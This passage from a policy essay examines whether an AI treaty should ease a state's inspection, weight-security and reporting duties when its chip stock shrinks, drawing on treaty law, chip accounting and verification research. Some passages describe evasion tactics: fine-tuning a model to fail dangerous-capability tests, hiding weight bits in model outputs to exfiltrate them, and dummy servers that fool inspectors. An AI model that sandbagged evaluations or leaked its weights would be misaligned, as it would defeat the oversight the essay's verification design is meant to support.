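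Slovenia moved in the other direction in 2000, when it asked to leave the list of developing countries and take on the stricter schedule as it prepared to join the European Union. Romania did the same in 2007. Voluntary moves like these cause few arguments, and both countries had a good reason to make them, since EU law already required them to phase out the chemicals quickly.

The Montreal Protocol can be generous to poorer countries because it mostly gives them more time. Armenia still had to stop using CFCs, and a few years' delay in a small economy did little damage to the ozone layer. As with the UN's deferrals, an AI treaty could copy this leniency for costs but not for inspections. A state that could no longer afford a new monitoring system might get more time to install it and some help paying for it, provided that inspectors could still visit in the meantime.

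### Can a state weaken its Paris pledge?

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country writes its own climate pledge and submits a new one every five years. Article 4.11 lets a country adjust its existing pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". The agreement doesn't specify whether a country may weaken its pledge.

Whether a country may weaken its pledge under the Paris Agreement became an urgent question in 2017, when the new American administration was considering staying in with a weaker one. Susan Biniaz, formerly the State Department's lead climate lawyer, and the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky argued in *Legal Issues Related to the Paris Agreement* (2017) that the agreement doesn't prohibit this. Article 4.11 permits a country to strengthen its pledge, but that doesn't ban it from weakening the pledge. The negotiators had also considered an explicit ban and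 left it out.

In *The Legality of Downgrading Nationally Determined Contributions under the Paris Agreement* (2017), Lavanya Rajamani and Jutta Brunnée argued against reading the agreement as letting countries change their pledges in either direction. On that reading, the words about enhancing ambition would have little purpose. The agreement also expects each new pledge to go further than the last and to reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". A treaty must be interpreted in good faith and in light of its purpose. Because this one is built around rising ambition, it would be strange to read it as allowing a country to lower its pledge whenever it liked.

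Rajamani and Brunnée seem to have the better account of the agreement's purpose, but the missing ban is hard to reconcile with it. The International Court of Justice strengthened their case in July 2025, when it found in an advisory opinion that countries have only limited discretion over their pledges, which must become more demanding over time. This applies most clearly to each new pledge. Its implications for a country that revises its current pledge are less clear.

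After an economic collapse, a country could also argue, perhaps rightly, that a lower pledge is its highest possible one, because the agreement judges ambition in light of a country's capabilities and circumstances. But a collapse usually cuts emissions too, which makes the old target easier to meet. State A's duties would similarly shrink with its chip stock, so hardship alone would be a weak reason for ending them.

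In practice, the legal answer has made little difference. In 2020, Brazil kept the percentage cut in its pledge but applied it to a higher estimate of past emissions, which raised its allowed greenhouse gas emissions in 2030 from 1.2 billion tonnes to about 1.6 billion. No treaty body stopped it, and Brazil restored the earlier level in 2023 after a change of government. Finke notes that only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted their new pledges by September 2025, although they were due that February. The United States has twice chosen to withdraw from the agreement. An AI treaty that didn't specify whether State A could reduce its own duties would invite the same dispute, and State A could act on its preferred reading long before the dispute was settled.

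### Which duties follow the danger

Weapons treaties mostly attach duties to the hazard itself, so inspection of uranium ends when the uranium is gone, and the duty to destroy nerve gas ends when the gas is gone. Under the Montreal Protocol, whose parties can tolerate delay, a country's wealth determines how much time and money it gets to comply. A state's past conduct affects how closely others monitor it and what they let it keep. Only the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff date makes a state's status permanent, for a reason that wouldn't apply to AI.

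Chips fit the first approach fairly well, because inspectors can compare the number a state has bought or made with the number it still has, has sold or has destroyed. They can also compare the work the chips could have done with the training the state declared, much as they did with South Africa's pilot plant. But small errors in this second comparison could hide whole training runs. At half their peak speed, State A's original 100,000 accelerators could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. South Africa's uncertainty about its waste was about 16% of the measured value, and an error of that size in State A's records would leave room for nearly five undeclared training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

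Model weights don't fit this approach. If someone takes ten kilograms of uranium from a store, a careful inspector can find the gap, but copying a model leaves the original file unchanged. Inspectors could watch State A delete its weights from every declared server and still not know whether a copy existed on an undeclared drive. Running a model doesn't use it up, either. The three grounds for ending nuclear safeguards would therefore almost never release State A from its duties to protect its weights.

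The IAEA's test for destroyed weapons parts is more promising, because it compares recovering an old part with making a new one. By that test, a hidden copy of State A's old model usually matters little once better models are free to download. The treaty would have to judge weights by what the model still makes possible, since inspectors can't show that the last copy has been deleted.

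## Does it matter why the compute shrank?

Two states with the same 30,000 chips and the same old models are about equally dangerous today, even if one lost its other chips to sanctions and the other chose to sell them. But the reason a state has fewer chips helps show how soon it could get them back and how far to trust its own figures. Many people would also think the reason affects what the state deserves.

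### Four ways to lose 70,000 chips

Suppose inspectors discover that State A hid a training run, and the other parties stop selling it chips. The best argument for easing State A's obligations is that the chips are gone, whoever was to blame, so keeping duties that no longer match any danger would only punish it a second time. A state that can never earn relief also has less reason to start complying again. But State A has already lied about its compute, so its claim to have only 30,000 chips deserves less trust than usual. Moving it to a lower tier would also let it benefit from the breach, because the sanctions it triggered would have helped end the inspections that exposed it.

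A rival might instead restrict chip sales for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The American regulation of November 2026 on rented chips also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The stated reason is that the chips might be diverted. If State A lost its compute this way, it could argue that it had kept every promise and that a competitor's decision had weakened it. But the competitor could reverse that decision quickly, and a state under export controls has a strong reason to smuggle chips, which makes the official count least reliable in this case.

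After a market collapse, State A can argue that it did nothing wrong and can't afford the duties. Aid donors haven't even insisted that a country be blameless, since the World Bank readmitted Zimbabwe after economic mismanagement. But a crash also makes chips cheap, so State A's government could buy its bankrupt companies' hardware for a fraction of the original price and give it to the army.

State A has the strongest moral claim because it reduced its compute voluntarily, which a safety treaty should encourage. It can prove the reduction by destroying the chips in front of inspectors. But it still has its money, suppliers and engineers, so it might need only four and a half months to rebuild, while a state under an effective embargo couldn't start.

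The state that most deserves relief may also be the one that can rebuild fastest, so a treaty that granted relief according to blame would sometimes release the riskier state first. It seems better to use the reason the compute shrank as evidence of how fast the state could rebuild and how honest it is.

### What general treaty law offers

If the treaty has no downgrade rule, State A could try to invoke two articles of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Article 61, on impossibility, lets a state leave a treaty if something indispensable for carrying it out has permanently disappeared, or suspend the treaty if the impossibility is temporary. Losing chips doesn't make any of State A's four duties impossible, though paying its share of the budget may be hard.

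Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, excludes changes that the parties foresaw, so a fall in chip stocks probably doesn't qualify. State A would also struggle to show that its loss had radically transformed the extent of its remaining obligations, because having fewer chips mostly reduces them.

Under both articles, a state can't rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of the treaty or of any other international obligation owed to another party. If State A's compute shrank because the other parties sanctioned it for hiding a training run, or for invading one of them, it could use neither article. State A might argue that its losses resulted from other governments' choice to impose sanctions, but that argument seems weak unless the sanctions were far out of proportion to the breach. The bar doesn't apply to a government that ruined its own AI industry through bad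 policy, because bad policy alone isn't a breach.

Even a good case would face procedural obstacles. Under Article 44, a state can normally invoke these grounds only against the whole treaty. It can invoke them against separable clauses alone only if the other parties' consent didn't essentially depend on those clauses, and smaller states may well have joined because the most powerful ones accepted inspections. Under Article 45, a state can lose the right to invoke Article 62 if its conduct shows that it accepted the treaty as still in force. State A could therefore damage its case by cooperating with inspectors for years while it asked for relief.

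State A would also have to notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months. If its rival objected, the two states would have to look for a peaceful settlement. If they hadn't reached one after 12 months, either could start conciliation.

### How Hungary lost every argument

The leading case on these articles is the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), which concerned dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty in 1977 to build them together for electricity, flood control and navigation. Hungary stopped work in 1989 because it feared for its environment and Budapest's water supply. Czechoslovakia began building a substitute on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty. In October Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river.

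Hungary gave five reasons for ending the treaty, and the International Court of Justice rejected them all. One was necessity, meaning that an emergency had forced it to act. The Court held that necessity can excuse a state for not performing its duties but doesn't end the treaty, and that the duties resume when the emergency is over. A failed power grid might similarly excuse State A for a late report, but it wouldn't move State A to a lighter tier.

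Hungary also argued that the treaty had become impossible to perform because its object, an environmentally sound joint investment, had disappeared. The Court answered that the treaty contained articles for adjusting the project to environmental needs, so the arrangement hadn't definitively ended. If joint operation was no longer possible, that was originally because Hungary hadn't done most of its share of the work, and it couldn't rely on its own breach. The Court also noted that governments negotiating the Vienna Convention in 1968 considered treating serious financial difficulties as impossibility and decided against it. State A would therefore get little help from Article 61 after a market collapse.

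The argument about changed circumstances was more promising. Between 1977 and 1992, both countries had abandoned communist rule and moved towards market economies, and the project had become less profitable. The Court held that the political conditions weren't closely enough connected to a treaty about energy, floods and shipping, and that the lower profits hadn't radically transformed the obligations. State A's case would be better in one respect, because chip stocks are much more closely related to the purpose of an AI treaty than communism was to the purpose of the dam treaty. But the Court said that states may use the plea only in exceptional cases, and the Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* interprets Article 62 the same way.

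The Court also rejected Hungary's remaining arguments, that Czechoslovakia had broken the treaty and that environmental law had changed. The first failed because Czechoslovakia hadn't yet diverted the river when Hungary gave notice. The Court found that both states had broken their obligations, but that the treaty was still in force and they had to negotiate.

The Court also rejected the argument that the diversion was a lawful response to Hungary's breach, because taking 80 to 90% of a shared river was disproportionate. The same limit could apply if an AI treaty promised State A access to chips and the other parties cut off that access after a breach. If the treaty promised no such access, the other parties could usually refuse to sell.

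The Vienna Convention didn't formally apply to the dam treaty, because both countries had ratified the convention too late. The Court instead applied matching rules of customary law, which also bind states outside the convention. This matters for an AI treaty because the United States has never ratified the convention.

The Court twice used the dam treaty's adjustment articles as a reason not to release Hungary from it. So a vague promise to "review obligations as circumstances change" could leave State A worse off than having no clause, because a court could cite the promise when rejecting State A's plea, even though the promise wouldn't entitle State A to anything.

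A downgrade clause with figures and deadlines avoids this problem. Drafters can include one because Article 57 of the convention lets a treaty provide for suspending its operation for one party. The clause can also lift a single duty, leaving the others in force, and restore it when the state rebuilds its compute. The general doctrines are meant for treaties that have broken down, and State A's case is more ordinary.

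### Should a state denied chips carry a major power's burdens?

State A's complaint about fairness is understandable. A rival has cut off its chip supply, yet State A still pays for inspectors and admits them as though it were a major power, while a neighbour that has always had 30,000 chips has only light duties.

The inspections could also help the rival. Scher and colleagues design their agreement to support independent verification by the United States and China. A country under American export controls might then have to let American inspectors count its remaining chips, and the inspectors would learn how well the controls were working.

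The reply is that the risk doesn't depend on why State A lost its compute. A pathogen made with State A's model would harm its victims just as much if State A had lost its chips unfairly. Finke thinks the important risks fall on all of humanity, including countries that develop no AI. Most of those countries didn't impose the export controls, so it's hard to see why their people should accept more danger to compensate State A.

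This reply is convincing for duties that reduce a danger, but it doesn't apply to the bill. The parties could charge each state according to its current share of their total compute. State A's contribution would then fall as its stock shrank, and nobody would have to decide who was to blame. They could also let a state refuse inspectors from any country that restricts its chip supply, much as states can already object to individual nuclear inspectors. The inspectorate could tell other governments whether State A was above or below the threshold without disclosing how much compute it had.

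Some unfairness would remain, because State A would have foreign inspectors in its data centres and its neighbour wouldn't. But the neighbour may not have the same kind of models.

### What the rival gains under each rule

A downgrade rule also affects whether a rival imposes export controls. Suppose that weakening State A is worth *w* a year to the rival, after subtracting its lost chip sales, and that having State A under inspection is worth *v* a year. Under a ratchet, inspections continue however many chips State A has, so the rival keeps *v* either way and gains from imposing controls if *w* is above zero.

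Under a symmetric rule, the rival loses the inspections when State A falls below the line. If that happens after *T* years and the rival discounts the future at a rate *r*, controls pay if

*w > v(1 + r)⁻ᵀ*

If *T* is 6.6 years, as under a complete embargo with 10% yearly losses, controls are worthwhile if *w* is more than 72% of *v* at a 5% discount rate, or more than 30% at a 20% discount rate. A symmetric rule therefore does little to restrain a government that cares mostly about the next few years. It would do more if State A rented many of its chips, because cutting those off could end the inspections almost at once.

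The rival could also avoid the loss by keeping State A just above the line. If the rival controlled the whole chip supply, it could let State A's stock fall to 51,000 and then license about 5,100 new chips a year to replace the ones that failed. State A would stay weak and under inspection. Its obvious response would be to scrap 1,001 chips to get below the line. At the earlier invented values of $10,000 a year per chip and $100 million a year for the duties, that would cost State A about $10 million a year and save it $100 million.

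Losing the inspections would hurt the rival, because controls are a poor substitute for them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the American controls don't by themselves provide a way to verify how buyers use chips, detect diversion through third countries or stop access through the cloud. Losing the inspections would also hurt every other country that relied on them, including those with no say in the rival's trade policy. This is probably the best argument against a symmetric rule.

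A ratchet has a different weakness. If easier access to chips is a main benefit of membership, a rival that cuts off State A's supply removes much of the state's reason to stay. North Korea cited hostile American policy and a resolution by the inspection agency when it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Many states don't recognise the withdrawal, as Finke notes, but State A could leave an AI treaty with a similar explanation.

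The parties could reduce the problem by agreeing not to restrict sales to states that comply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would restrict bulk exports of leading chips to states that inspectors hadn't found compliant. If noncompliance were the only ground for refusing chips, State A would rarely lose access to them through no fault of its own.

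The United States seems unlikely to accept that limit now. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said in November 2026 that Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. The article also cites a CNBC report that tighter chip access, together with limits on distillation, could widen the gap between American and Chinese models through 2027. A government that expects that advantage won't give up its controls without getting much in return, so drafters should assume that some parties will restrict other parties' access to chips.

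When a rival's controls shrink a state's compute, a duty-by-duty rule works better than either a ratchet or a symmetric rule. The state would be released only from duties that had nothing left to cover, and inspections of its remaining chips would continue.

### When several causes operate at once

If a rule depends on why compute shrank, someone has to establish the cause, and China's supply of Nvidia's H200 chip shows how hard that can be. In July 2026 the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China despite American approvals (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Chinese government was itself limiting purchases. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the government planned to let leading companies buy some, perhaps fewer than 200,000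 in total, while protecting China's chip industry and addressing security concerns.

Electricity then became a third obstacle. When the first shipments arrived, most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which couldn't power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 can do about as much arithmetic as an H100, so those chips would add a third to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China.

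American controls, Chinese industrial policy and a lack of electricity all contributed to the shortage, and their relative importance changed within months. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so under that law the chips had already arrived in China. If a treaty gave relief only to victims of foreign controls, a government could refuse imports and still claim relief by blaming its rival for the shortage.

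Better data wouldn't fully settle why a state's compute shrank. Suppose State A had 100,000 chips, and an embargo alone would have cut that stock by 40% and a market crash alone by half. Together they leave 30,000 chips (100,000 × 0.6 × 0.5). The embargo accounts for 40,000 of the 70,000 lost chips (57%) if it is counted first, but only 20,000 (29%) if it is counted second, and neither order is more correct. Either cause alone would have left State A with at least 50,000 chips and still in the heavy tier. Each could also have made the other worse, for example if investors abandoned State A's companies because of the embargo.

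### Ignoring the cause, or barring relief during a breach

A rule that ignores the cause avoids these disputes. State A could apply for a downgrade however it lost its chips, and inspectors would examine only what it still had and how soon it could rebuild. This is a sensible starting point, since the danger depends on those facts. Its weakness is that a state caught hiding chips could apply the next day. The state would probably fail a strict exit test, but inspectors would still have to spend time on an application from a government that had just deceived them.

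The alternative is to ignore the cause except while a finding of breach is in force. During that time State A would get no relief, even if it really had lost the chips. Once it had corrected the breach and the finding had ended, it could apply like any other state, including for losses that the sanctions had caused. The treaty body would only have to check whether a finding was in force on the date of the application, and wouldn't have to decide how much of the loss came from sanctions.

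This rule is slightly better, provided the finding is hard to abuse. An accusation by another party shouldn't be enough. Finke notes that the United States and Russia have each accused the other of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, so a bar based on accusations could block almost anyone. The absence of a clean report shouldn't be enough either, since inspectors took until 2010 to reach their formal conclusion about South Africa. An independent panel should make the finding, set out what State A has to correct, and review the finding by a fixed date. If the rival could veto ending the finding, it could keep the bar in place indefinitely.

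The bar should also be narrower than the one in the Vienna Convention. A breach of an unrelated trade agreement gives inspectors little evidence about whether State A is hiding chips, and State A's rival could probably find such a breach whenever it wanted. Only breaches that bear on the treaty's own safeguards should count, such as false declarations, hidden training runs or blocked inspections.

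## Which duties could end, and on what proof?

State A's four duties guard against different things, so they need not all end at the same time. The table below divides them further and adds a few duties that a real heavy tier would probably include. The last column follows from the earlier evidence on what State A keeps after its chips are gone.

| Concerns | Duty | What it guards against | What should happen when compute falls |
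|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Admit inspectors to data centres | Secret training, misuse on a large scale | Ends for each chip that State A can show is gone |
| Chips | Report computing capacity | Unnoticed rebuilding | Gets lighter but continues |
| Chips | Pay for the inspectorate | No particular danger | Falls with State A's share of the parties' compute |
| Weights | Keep weights secure | Theft of a dangerous model | Fades as freely available models catch up |
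| Weights | Don't sell or give away weights | Spread of a dangerous model | Fades in the same way |
| Weights | Limit what users can do with a model | Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Fades in the same way, apart from bans that bind every state |
| Know-how | Report large training runs | A new dangerous model | Continues while State A has enough chips for one |
| Know-how | Report research on AI methods | Methods that do more with fewer chips | Continues, whatever the chip count |

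Research reports may matter even more after a state's supply of chips falls, because the shortage gives it a stronger reason to look for methods that need fewer chips. The duties on model weights should fade only if the treaty lets other developers keep releasing better models.

### Attaching duties to chips instead of states

A treaty could avoid many downgrade decisions by having no tiers for the chip duties. The draft by Scher and colleagues largely does this. Each party keeps a register of every cluster above the 16-chip limit, listing the chips' location, type and serial numbers, and updates it at least every 90 days. A party must give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the treaty's technical body must approve the move. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction.

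Under these rules State A wouldn't have to apply for anything, because its register would get shorter as it destroyed or sold chips. A neighbour that had always owned 30,000 chips would face the same inspections, which answers much of State A's complaint about fairness. The rules would also give nobody a reason to stop at 49,999 chips.

The drawback is that small owners face the same rules as large ones. A university with 17 H100s would have to keep them at a declared site. The draft softens this by letting the technical body use different methods at different sites, depending on how likely the chips are to be used for AI work and how sensitive the site is.

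Some of the draft's duties fall on the state itself and would continue even if it had no chips left. Each party must search its own territory for undeclared clusters. It must open a suspected site within 24 hours if the Executive Council calls for an inspection, up to 20 times a year. It also needs an agency that keeps in touch with AI researchers and penalises banned research, and it may have to let American and Chinese officials interview people who used to work on restricted topics. Scher and colleagues think this oversight of researchers is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them. They cite the precedent of a centre that several governments set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work.

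The larger gap is the model weights that already exist. The draft limits further training of older models to 10²³ operations, but it mostly relies on stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has, a treaty would also have to control how people run models, which requires more invasive measures. State A may already have a dangerous model. It could run the model on a cluster too small to declare, so duties that apply only to chips wouldn't cover it.

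### Accounting for 70,000 chips

Inspectors should have recorded the serial numbers of all 100,000 chips when State A entered the heavy tier. They then have to find out what happened to 70,000 known chips and check that no others have arrived. This is much easier than searching a country for an unknown number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that if a treaty tracks every new chip, inspectors need to look for hidden ones only when a state joins.

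Destruction is the easiest loss to prove, because inspectors can watch it and issue a certificate. Claims that chips wore out need more care. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, State A would lose about 450 of its 100,000 chips a year. If it reported 20,000 failures, inspectors should ask to see the failed chips.

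When State A has sold chips, the buyer should have to show them, because contracts and shipping records aren't enough proof. Avellar and Grunewald give document checks their lowest rating for effectiveness because companies can forge papers and hide behind complicated ownership. If the buyer's country is also a party to the treaty, its register should list the same serial numbers. If the chips went somewhere inspectors can't go, State A has shown only that it no longer has them, and the treaty should probably keep counting them until someone finds out who has them.

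Storage is easier to fake than destruction. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers after the real machines had gone. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend reading the equipment's labels and also checking that it works.

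Inspectors don't have to test every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips in a store are fakes, a random sample of *n* chips will include at least one fake with probability

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

Suppose State A puts all 70,000 chips in a sealed warehouse and 1% of them are dummies. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper version for chips in use abroad, in which officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy. A treaty inspectorate could do the same, using its own local office instead of an embassy.

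Missing 1% would leave State A with 700 secret chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations on those chips would take about four and a half years, but one of 10²⁴ would take only 17 days. The sample size should therefore depend on which runs the treaty is meant to prevent.

Chips in a sealed warehouse should still count towards State A's total, even if they are real, because State A could have them running again in weeks. The seal is only a reason to inspect them less often.

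### Chips abroad and chips in hiding

The exit test also has to cover what State A's companies rent or own in other countries. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which cloud providers work out each customer's use from their billing records and logs:

*operations = peak speed × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips*

A company that rents 20,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at half their peak speed can perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If it splits the job evenly among four providers, each sees only a quarter of that, so the providers would have to share their records to see the total. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest reports twice a year, which is too infrequent because State A could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations on 30,000 chips with more than four months left before the next report.

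Some doubt will remain about hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one. They warn that this is a single analysis, and that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government is trying hard to conceal them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site would make sense only for an owner who cared more about secrecy than cost. It would be easiest to spot during construction, by watching the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

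A treaty can allow for chips that inspectors miss by adding a margin to the declared stock. If inspectors think they could have missed 10,000 chips, they should treat State A's declared 30,000 as 40,000. The margin can be smaller when State A's purchase records, power use and serial numbers all agree.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Finke argues that a condition for relaxing a treaty should reflect the real risk and be easy to verify, but that making it better at one usually makes it worse at the other. The exit test has this problem. Inspectors can check a chip count fairly well, but it is weak evidence of what State A's models can do. Deleting the models would remove more of the danger, but nobody can verify that they have been deleted.

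Computer scientists have a narrower kind of proof, called a proof of secure erasure, in which a verifier seeks evidence that a device has wiped its memory. The verifier might send enough random data to fill the memory and then ask questions that the device can answer in time only if it has stored all the data. A device could cheat by getting another computer to answer. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues designed three protocols that work even when the device has outside help, provided that its connection to the helper is relatively slow (*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, 2024). *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) continues this work.

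Even a perfect proof covers only one device at one time. A 10-gigabit connection can copy a model the size of Amazon Ergo in 15 minutes, so State A could make a copy the day before the inspectors arrive.

Removing a model's dangerous knowledge is no better a substitute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this technique is one to five years away, describes current methods as insufficient, and notes that the removal might also have to survive later fine-tuning. Removal also wouldn't affect copies made earlier.

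Secure custody is more practical, because it makes further copies harder to steal. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who controls the server running a model and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. Their defence checks whether the model would have produced those answers, allowing for small random differences between honest runs. They tested it on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, much smaller than Ergo. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same problem with statistical tests that stay reliable however often the monitor checks the results.

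Slowing a theft can be enough to make it pointless. At State A's 27 million tokens a second, a thief who could hide one bit in each token would have all of Ergo in under four days. If checks cut that to a hundredth of a bit per token, the theft would take just over a year, and by then a better model would probably be free to download.

These methods protect State A from thieves but don't protect other countries from State A, which can copy its own files whenever it likes. A treaty should therefore keep the security duties in force until the best freely available model is at least as dangerous as State A's. Testers would run both models through the same private tests of dangerous skills, such as planning a cyberattack or helping a novice make a pathogen. If the free model did at least as well, the security duties would end for State A's model.

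State A would have a reason to make its model look weak, perhaps by fine-tuning it to fail. Testing each model soon after training would help, because inspectors could compare the model's later score with its earlier one. State A might also refuse to hand over a secret model. Scher and colleagues' draft lets officials test models inside a monitored data centre without giving other parties access to them, and the same arrangement could work here.

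### What inspectors could do now

Much of the chip test could start soon, because Avellar and Grunewald chose methods they think governments could introduce within about a year. Besides visits and random returns, these include a location check that measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server nearby. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and a network of servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The check works only on chips that are switched on and connected, so it can't locate chips stored in a warehouse.

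It's harder to verify how State A uses the chips it keeps. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. These could provide some assurance with little preparation, although their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The other three use security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around these three until researchers make substantial progress.

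There has been some progress since then. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture the traffic entering and leaving a cluster so that both sides could check it later, but the design is only schematic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use and a chip registry as achievable without basic research. It cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

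For the next few years, an exit test would have to rely mainly on serial numbers, site visits and people who might talk. That evidence is probably enough to show that State A destroyed 70,000 chips, but it isn't enough to show what a secret model can do or that no copy of it exists.

### How long to wait, and how quickly duties should return

A waiting period filters out temporary falls. State A could rebuild in about four and a half months if it could buy chips, so if it can buy them and still stays small for a year, it probably isn't planning a quick return. Under an embargo, staying small is much weaker evidence, because State A has no choice and could start rebuilding the day the embargo ended.

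The treaty therefore also needs a snap-back, which brings a lapsed duty back automatically when a stated condition recurs. It has to work faster than State A can rebuild:

*time between counts + time to decide + time to send inspectors < rebuild time*

Inspectors would return in 127 days, given Scher and colleagues' 90-day register, a month for the decision and a week for travel. State A would need about 135 days to rebuild. That margin of about eight days is too small, and State A could easily rebuild before the inspectors returned if it had kept its old buildings and power connections.

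Triggering the snap-back when State A orders chips would be much safer than waiting until inspectors count them. The draft requires 14 days' notice before any transfer, which would give inspectors time to arrive before the chips. The snap-back should also happen without a vote, because any member of Scher and colleagues' Executive Council could block it.

Some duties can end without a waiting period. Once inspectors have watched State A destroy a chip, they gain nothing by inspecting its empty slot for another year. The waiting period matters for the lighter tier, because inspectors visit less often there and would take longer to notice a mistake.

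### Weighing a duty's cost against the harm it prevents

Proof will rarely be complete, so the treaty body also needs a way to decide what to do about the remaining doubt. A simple rule is to keep a duty while

*p × L > k*

Here *p* is how much the duty lowers the yearly chance of a disaster, *L* is the loss if the disaster happens, and *k* is what the duty costs everyone each year, including State A and the inspectorate.

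Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion, and each duty lowers its yearly chance by 1 in 50,000. Each duty then prevents $20 million of expected harm a year. The costs below are also invented, but they fit the earlier assumption that State A's duties cost $100 million a year. The other $20 million is its contribution to the budget. The rule doesn't apply to that contribution because it only moves money and doesn't itself prevent harm.

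| Duty | Yearly cost | Smallest reduction in yearly risk that justifies it | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections on the scale needed for 100,000 chips | $60 million | 1 in 17,000 | No |
| Inspections of the remaining 30,000 chips | $18 million | 1 in 56,000 | Yes, narrowly |
| Security for weights | $15 million | 1 in 67,000 | Yes |
| Reports of research and training runs | $5 million | 1 in 200,000 | Yes |

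So the same small risk justifies a cheap duty but not an expensive one. It also supports shrinking the inspections instead of ending them.

Whether a duty is worth its cost can change over time. Suppose a new model's security rules cost $15 million a year and at first prevent $120 million of expected harm a year, but that benefit halves every six months as free models catch up. After 18 months the benefit has fallen to $15 million a year, the same as the cost, and the rules should end.

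The obvious objection is that nobody knows *p* or *L* to within a factor of ten. A government that fears human extinction could put *L* at a thousand times the figure used here. Full inspections would then be worthwhile if they lowered the yearly risk by just 1 in 17 million, and State A would in practice be under a ratchet. State A, meanwhile, would exaggerate *k*.

This is a serious problem if the rule is used to decide whether any duties should remain, but it matters less for choosing between them. If two duties guard against the same disaster, *L* is the same for both and cancels out. With the figures in the table, reports give 12 times as much protection per dollar as full inspections, however bad the disaster would be. An independent panel could rank the duties this way and end the one that gives the least protection per dollar first, although it would still have to estimate how much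 each duty lowers the risk.

### State A under each rule

The next table compares the four rules when State A loses 10% of its chips each year under an embargo and when it loses 70,000 at once. The asymmetric rule is the earlier example, which requires three years below 40,000 chips. Under the duty-by-duty rule, State A must report large training runs as long as it has enough chips to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations within 90 days, which is about 13,000.

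| Rule | Slow embargo | Sudden loss of 70,000 chips | If State A rebuilds to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way ratchet | All duties continue | All duties continue | Nothing changes |
| Symmetric | All end after 6.6 years | All end the same day | All return at 50,000 |
| Asymmetric | All end after 11.7 years | All end after three years | All return at 50,000 |
| Duty-by-duty | Inspections shrink each year; security rules for the original models end as free ones catch up; training reports end after 19.5 years | Inspections shrink once State A accounts for the chips; security rules end as free models catch up; training reports end after about eight years | Inspections grow with the stock; security rules cover any new models |

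The symmetric rule does worst after a sudden loss, because it ends the security rules on the day State A's weights are most up to date. The asymmetric rule avoids this, but it requires State A to guard its old models for years after anyone could download better ones. It then stops requiring training reports while State A can still finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 40 days. A ratchet avoids this problem because it keeps every duty, including some that have long been pointless.

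Under the duty-by-duty rule, the security rules could end within a year and the training reports might last for two decades, which fits the dangers much better than a single date. This rule also requires the most work, because inspectors have to account for chips, test models and estimate training capacity, and State A can dispute each result. A new inspectorate might do better to start with the asymmetric rule and separate only the security rules for weights, which a single date fits worst.

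### An illustrative clause

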